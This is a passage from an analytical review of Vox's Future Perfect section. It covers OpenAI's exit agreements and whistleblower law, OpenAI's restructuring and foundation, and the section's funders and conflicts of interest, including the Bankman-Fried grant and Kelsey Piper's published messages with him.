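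The low count doesn't prove that OpenAI left people out of the release. One former employee explained in the comments that the release email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they had to ask OpenAI's permission before telling anyone about the release. Others may have been equally cautious, or may not have wanted to discuss it.

Beth Barnes, who runs research at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had signed a non-disparagement clause and later received an email releasing her from it. She wasn't sure the email was legally binding, because the original contract required both sides to sign any change. But she thought other pressures did more to discourage criticism of AI companies. Confidentiality agreements prevent researchers from using what they saw inside the companies. Companies can also make life harder for critics' friends and collaborators,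 and many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts.

Piper also worried that, even with the release, OpenAI could exclude former employees from tender offers. OpenAI told her that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. But it didn't promise never to exclude someone for criticising the company or refusing to sign a document.

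### From one company's contracts to whistleblower law

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to set up anonymous ways for employees to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared the protest with employees' earlier disputes with Meta and Google over the harms of technology.

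The exit agreements gave the signatories a vivid example, but some of their grievances were older. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the forecaster whom Matthews later praised, had worked on the superalignment team until OpenAI fired him that spring. According to his account, which the blogger Zvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing a memo with the board after a security incident. He said the company later fired him for leaking information, but told him he would have kept his job if he hadn't written the memo. Employees with experiences like his had reason to want safer ways to raise concerns even without Vox's reporting.

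In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They argued that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting wrongdoing to the government, partly by making them give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. Piper's articles focused instead on public criticism and the threat to people's pay.

The same month, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some departing employees to promise never to criticise it and never to mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and had been removing them since 1 June. He said anyone who had signed could now say so, and apologised that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this.

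Habryka objected that the agreements he knew of had been perfectly clear. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that his had explicitly banned him from discussing the agreement itself, and said that the company had since released him. But Anthropic had never threatened anyone's vested equity. A person who refused its terms would lose a severance payment, which is much less frightening than losing years of earnings.

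Less than two weeks after Piper's articles appeared, Anthropic began changing its contracts, so the scandal at OpenAI may well have prompted it to look at them. McCandlish didn't say that it had. Anthropic explained the change publicly only after Habryka wrote about it.

The link between Vox's reporting and new laws is weaker. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers. It doesn't protect someone who takes the same concerns to a journalist, as Kokotajlo did. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would stop employees from signing away their right to report dangers. OpenAI's contracts were an obvious example for supporters of both measures. But legislators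 also had the open letter, the complaint to the securities regulator and years of lobbying by safety groups to consider, so it is unclear how much Vox's reporting contributed.

### Who owns OpenAI's promise?

Piper's articles had also raised the larger question of whether OpenAI would keep its promise to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it completed a long and bitterly disputed restructuring. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of OpenAI Group.

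Sara Herschander examined the result in Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (March 2026). The foundation's stake in OpenAI was then worth about $180 billion, more than twice the assets of the Gates Foundation. It had given away about $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 community groups, such as food banks and after-school programmes. Most of the groups had little to do with AI, and several belonged to a coalition that had opposed the restructuring.

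Herschander pointed out that the foundation can't quickly spend most of its wealth, because that wealth is in shares of a private company. But her main concern was whether the foundation would ever stand up to the business. OpenAI says the foundation has the final word on safety and security, but Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told Herschander that it would never make a decision that was bad for the company. In a 2022 interview, Altman had assured Bracy that OpenAI was too powerful to let investors drive it. Herschander also disclosed that Vox Media has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

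Six days after the article, the chair of the foundation's board published *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), which described how the foundation was starting to use its money. There is no sign that Vox prompted the announcement, and a foundation of that size would have had to explain its plans eventually.

The foundation's accounts have since given a firmer idea of its wealth. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cited a New York Times report that this made it the largest charity in the United States. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly 0.025% of what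 it owned.

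## Do its funders and its ties to effective altruism compromise it?

Future Perfect has depended on donors since it began, and some of them have had a stake in what it covers, including two who invested in Anthropic. Vox Media signed a contract with OpenAI, and two of the section's senior journalists left for a grantmaker they had praised in print. There is little sign that any of this biased the coverage, but readers need to know about the ties to judge for themselves.

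### The donors after Rockefeller

The Rockefeller Foundation didn't renew its grant. Piper told the 2019 conference that the section was quite different from what the foundation normally funded, and that the foundation wasn't especially unhappy with the results. She said other donors had agreed to fund the work for another year, but she couldn't yet name them.

The EA Forum wiki lists Future Perfect's main funders as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. Animal Charity Evaluators recommends animal charities, much as GiveWell recommends charities that help people. The wiki doesn't give the size of Animal Charity Evaluators' grant.

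McClave works at Jane Street, a Manhattan trading firm, and he and his wife, Emily Berger, are the officers of BEMC. In *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group*, Tolan (2024) reported for CNN that BEMC had given Future Perfect about $2.5 million in recent years. That is more than six times the Rockefeller grant. A separate nonprofit that the couple run gave $7.2 million in 2022 to the main pro-Biden group that does not name its donors, so their interests also overlap with Vox's political coverage.

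It is unclear who funds Future Perfect in 2026. Grants cover its three reporting fellows, but Vox Media didn't name the grantmakers in its advertisement for the posts. In the ethics policy in force in July, Vox (2026) says only that it takes money from advertisers, members, foundations and individuals, and refers readers to a separate page about funding.

### An investor in Anthropic

McClave invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, in 2021 and 2022. The company raised $124 million in the first and $580 million in the second, according to the EA Forum. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, led the second round. His family foundation also gave to Future Perfect in 2022.

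An investor in Anthropic could gain if Vox's readers came to see Anthropic as the responsible AI company. Matthews's 2023 profile is the obvious place to look for such a slant, but Matthews disclosed that a funder had invested in the company. He also included the company's critics, whom an article meant to protect that investment would probably have left out. It is harder to rule out subtler effects, such as an influence on which companies seem interesting enough to profile.

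Vox's current policy might not have required Matthews to mention the investment. Vox promises disclosure when it writes about a company with which it has "a current grant funding or investment relationship". But the grant money came from McClave's foundation, while McClave had invested his own money in Anthropic. The word "current" also weakens the policy, because a donor can hold shares for years after a grant ends. Under a broader clause, staff should disclose conflicts "when editorially appropriate", which leaves the decision to editors.

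### The contract with OpenAI

Vox Media announced its partnership with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, a week after Piper published leaked OpenAI documents. According to OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), ChatGPT would draw on Vox Media's publications, credit them and send readers to them. Vox Media would use OpenAI's technology to build products for its readers and advertisers.

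Many Vox Media journalists were unhappy with the OpenAI deal. The New York Magazine Union (2024), which represents staff at another of the company's titles, complained that its members, who had been trying since March to negotiate rules on AI, first heard of the deal on the day of the announcement. The Vox Media Union also had "serious concerns", including the effect on its members and the ethics of generative AI, according to *Journalists deeply troubled by OpenAI’s content deals with Vox, The Atlantic* (2024). Leaving the newsroom out treated the staff poorly, but it also makes it unlikely that Vox's reporters had softened their work to help win the contract.

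Piper kept writing critically about OpenAI afterwards. That autumn, in *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, Piper disclosed the partnership near the top and asked whether OpenAI was about to underpay its own nonprofit. The nonprofit controlled the business, owned much of OpenAI's intellectual property and had a right to all profits above a cap, which for most investors was 100 times their investment. Press reports suggested that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company, worth at least $37 billion. The blogger Zvi thought a fair price would be a majority of the shares, or at least $80 billion.

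Piper didn't accept Elon Musk's accusation that OpenAI had planned a bait and switch from the start. But she wrote that the phrase would be fair if the nonprofit ended up with a quarter of the company when careful estimates put its share above half, and a year later the nonprofit got 26%.

Herschander disclosed the deal again in 2026. A licensing contract is neither a grant nor an investment, so Vox seems to have disclosed more here than the specific promise in its policy requires.

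### Leaving for Coefficient Giving

At the 2019 conference, Piper said Future Perfect probably wouldn't accept money directly from the Centre for Effective Altruism or from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. She thought it would make it harder for readers, "and possibly us", to feel that the writers were free to say what they liked. Open Philanthropy gave away money mainly for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and was already one of the most important funders in effective altruism.

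Matthews joined Coefficient Giving in December 2025 as an associate program officer, working on grants from its Abundance and Growth Fund, according to its *Dylan Matthews* page. Walsh joined in August 2026.

A journalist's move to an organisation raises a concern about their earlier coverage rather than about newsroom funding, because reporters who hope to work somewhere have a reason to cover it favourably. In December 2022, Matthews called Open Philanthropy "a much more normal organization" than Bankman-Fried's charities and recommended its professionalism to the rest of the effective altruism movement. But that was three years before he went to work there, and he had been an effective altruist for much longer, so he had reason to admire it even without the prospect of a job.

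Walsh's case is more awkward. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name in a press release on 18 November 2025, and Vox published Walsh's interview with the grantmaker's chief executive, Alexander Berger, the same day. In the introduction, reprinted in QOSHE's *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), Walsh praised the grantmaker's "resources and the rigor". Walsh also gave two of the press release's main figures, more than $4 billion in grants since 2014 and an estimated 100,000 lives saved.

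The introduction named the Abundance and Growth Fund but didn't mention that Matthews was about to work on it, though his move had been public for a month. Vox sometimes puts disclosures at the end of an article, so that omission alone doesn't mean Vox kept the connection from readers. There is also no sign that Walsh was already discussing the job he himself took nine months later.

Vox's policy gives family relationships, personal investments and political activity as examples of conflicts of interest, but doesn't mention former colleagues or future employers. Two senior former colleagues now work at Coefficient Giving, so Future Perfect has good reason to mention them whenever it writes about the organisation.

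### Bankman-Fried's grant

In August 2022, Building a Stronger Future, a foundation run by Sam Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe, gave Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023. Three months later, Sam's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed with billions of dollars of customers' money missing.

Vox had already spent $14,000 of the grant, according to The Washington Post's *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022). A spokesperson gave the same figure to the sports and culture site Defector for *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*, and said Future Perfect would hand over the balance "if and when a restitution fund is created". Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant*, which credited the story to Oliver Darcy of CNN, quoted the spokesperson as saying that $14,000 "was suspended", probably a slip for "expended",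 the word in the statement to Defector.

That left $186,000, and it is unclear whether Vox ever paid it back. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had received $1.6 million from the same foundation and promised in December 2022 to return it. Nearly a year later, ProPublica (2022) added a note to its announcement saying it had reached an agreement with the group recovering money for FTX's customers. The delay supports Matthews's claim at the time that doing the right thing with the grant was more complicated than "just giving it back".

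Should Vox have taken the money at all? Chris Roush, then a university dean, told The Washington Post that newsrooms should examine donors as carefully as information from sources. Richard Tofel, a veteran media executive, said nobody seemed to doubt at the time that Bankman-Fried had an enormous fortune.

Matthews wrote in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) that he wished Future Perfect hadn't accepted the grant, but he didn't think the decision was wrong given what the staff knew. Newsrooms were short of funds, and there was little reason to think Bankman-Fried's money was stolen.

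This defence seems inconsistent with the rest of the article, in which Matthews called cryptocurrency as a whole "a kind of royal scam". In the month of the grant, he had also called FTX's celebrity advertising "morally questionable". With those views, he had more reason than most to ask where the money came from. He also revealed that people in Bankman-Fried's charitable and political networks had emailed him ideas a couple of times and copied in Bankman-Fried, but he didn't say what came of them.

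### The messages

On 13 November 2022, just after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Piper messaged Bankman-Fried on Twitter. She had interviewed him by video for a profile that summer. According to Vox's *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*, she didn't expect an answer, because people under criminal investigation rarely talk to reporters. He replied two nights later, and they exchanged messages for more than an hour.

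The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried says 'f*ck regulators' in wide-ranging interview with Vox* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried told Piper regulators "make everything worse", although he had spent heavily on appearing to cooperate with them. He regretted filing for bankruptcy and thought he had two weeks to raise $8 billion. When Piper pressed him on whether FTX had lent out its customers' deposits, he said it was "messier and more organic than that".

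Piper also asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he seemed to agree. Critics of effective altruism immediately took this as proof that the movement was a sham, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*. Commenters on an EA Forum post, *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, pointed out that Piper had been asking about moral limits, such as a rule against doing wrong even for a good cause. He may have meant that he never believed in those limits but still believed he should do as much good as possible. That would be more uncomfortable for effective altruists than simple hypocrisy, because it would mean he had followed some of their ideas too far.

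Hours after Vox published the messages, Bankman-Fried wrote that he had been talking to a friend and hadn't meant them to be public. Piper denied that they were friends. In the Forum discussion, she said she had gone over the rules for speaking on and off the record with him in May, and that he had been impatient because he already knew them. He had also just given interviews to two national newspapers. Before publishing, she emailed him from her Vox account to say she was writing about what he had told her and to check that nobody had hacked his Twitter account. He confirmed that it was him and didn't object.

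Some effective altruists thought Piper had misled Sam Bankman-Fried. Her messages were casual, with emoji reactions, and she never asked outright whether she could quote him, perhaps because he would have refused. Piper admitted that she would have reminded most people that they were on the record, but she thought a missing $10 billion justified taking less care with him. She also corrected her first account, in which she had written that he was "comfortable" with publication.

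Her email gave an experienced interviewee a clear chance to object, although she wasn't asking for permission. Journalists don't normally need a subject's consent to publish, and the public had an obvious interest in what he said.

In 2019 Piper told effective altruists that if GiveWell were found to be "fraudulently buying yachts", Future Perfect would report it in detail. Bankman-Fried was a tougher case because he had given large sums to the movement and to Future Perfect. Piper published his most damaging remarks within a day and told the Forum, "It is not my job to protect EA".

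By then, though, Bankman-Fried had no more money to give, and other newsrooms were pursuing him too. Investigating him that summer, when he was rich and widely admired, would have taken more independence. Matthews had written a long article about effective altruism's sudden wealth, and later admitted that he had expected Bankman-Fried to spend billions on very good causes. Many professional investors and financial reporters also missed the fraud.

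### What Matthews blamed

In his December article, Matthews called the effective altruism movement "deeply immature and myopic". He thought it had let philosophers' thought experiments shape practical decisions, and had let Bankman-Fried give away his fortune without a professional foundation to keep him at a distance.

Matthews also blamed utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, when people follow it without limits. Bankman-Fried had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each round raises the average number of Earths by 2%, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the average is about 22% higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840. Matthews suspected that Bankman-Fried had run his companies in much the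 same way.

But Matthews didn't blame longtermism or billionaires' philanthropy. He argued that most longtermist money went to preventing pandemics and other disasters, which was worth doing anyway, and that American reformers have few sources of money other than the rich. Defector called the article "an arrogant defense of EA and its priors". Chappell (2022), writing from inside the movement in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, agreed with much of the diagnosis but thought Matthews then took it in a mistaken direction.

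Matthews had an interest in defending rich donors, since they paid for his section. But he included a good example against his own case. In the early twentieth century, the Garland Fund helped pay for the legal campaign that ended school segregation. The scholar Megan Ming Francis argues that its money also drew the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) away from its fight against lynching, which mattered more to Black activists at the time. A donor can influence a newsroom in the same way, by paying for some subjects and not others, without asking to change an article.

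### Critics outside and inside the movement

Defector made a similar objection. It dismissed the idea that Bankman-Fried had bought favourable coverage, and complained that newsrooms had come to depend on rich patrons because they had so few other ways to survive. It argued for public funding and democratic control of newsrooms, which might reduce the problem but weren't available to Vox in 2022.

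Three years later, a different grant drew sharper criticism. In December 2025 Vox launched The Case for Growth, a series separate from Future Perfect, funded by the foundation of John Arnold, a billionaire former energy trader. Arnold sits on the board of Meta, which needs huge amounts of electricity for AI, and he has said the company wanted him for his knowledge of energy. Adam Johnson, in Radio Free's *How Vox’s new Silicon Valley-funded ‘Abundance’ vertical* (2025), complained that the series promoted faster building and more energy while taking the benefits of AI for granted. Walsh, who still oversaw Future Perfect, wrote several of the articles Johnson criticised, including one on how AI could help scientists find new ideas.

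Johnson showed that the series suited Arnold's interests, but not that Arnold had influenced it. Walsh may have believed what he wrote. Johnson's criticism of the disclosure was stronger. Vox named the foundation at the end of every article, but Johnson thought it should also have explained what Arnold and Meta stood to gain. Few readers would recognise Arnold's name, let alone know that he was on Meta's board. Arnold has also funded The Argument, the magazine Piper joined, so she still worked for a publication with this kind of funding after she left Vox.

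Other newsrooms have done worse on disclosure. The Intercept, an investigative news site, took $500,000 from Bankman-Fried's foundation to cover pandemics and biosafety. On 11 November 2022 it published an article that discussed his political spending without mentioning the grant. It told Defector that the omission was a mistake and added notes to its articles about Bankman-Fried.

Effective altruists have also criticized the section. In January 2019, three months after its launch, the EA Forum user kbog posted a critique titled *Vox's "Future Perfect" column frequently has flawed journalism*. Others worried about how the section would represent them. Piper told the conference that many people's only knowledge of effective altruism might come from Future Perfect, which she found "a little bit scary". She accepted that many readers would connect it with the movement despite the section's neutral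 name.

After FTX collapsed, the connection became a problem for Vox as well. Matthews told readers that Future Perfect was "inspired by" effective altruism but not part of it. He wrote that he was an effective altruist but that his editor and most of his colleagues weren't. He also wrote that he had given tens of thousands of dollars to charities recommended by GiveWell, which the section often covers. Vox's 2026 policy tells staff not to donate to causes that "could compromise their journalistic coverage", but it doesn't explain how that applies to a writer who covers malaria and gives to a malaria charity.
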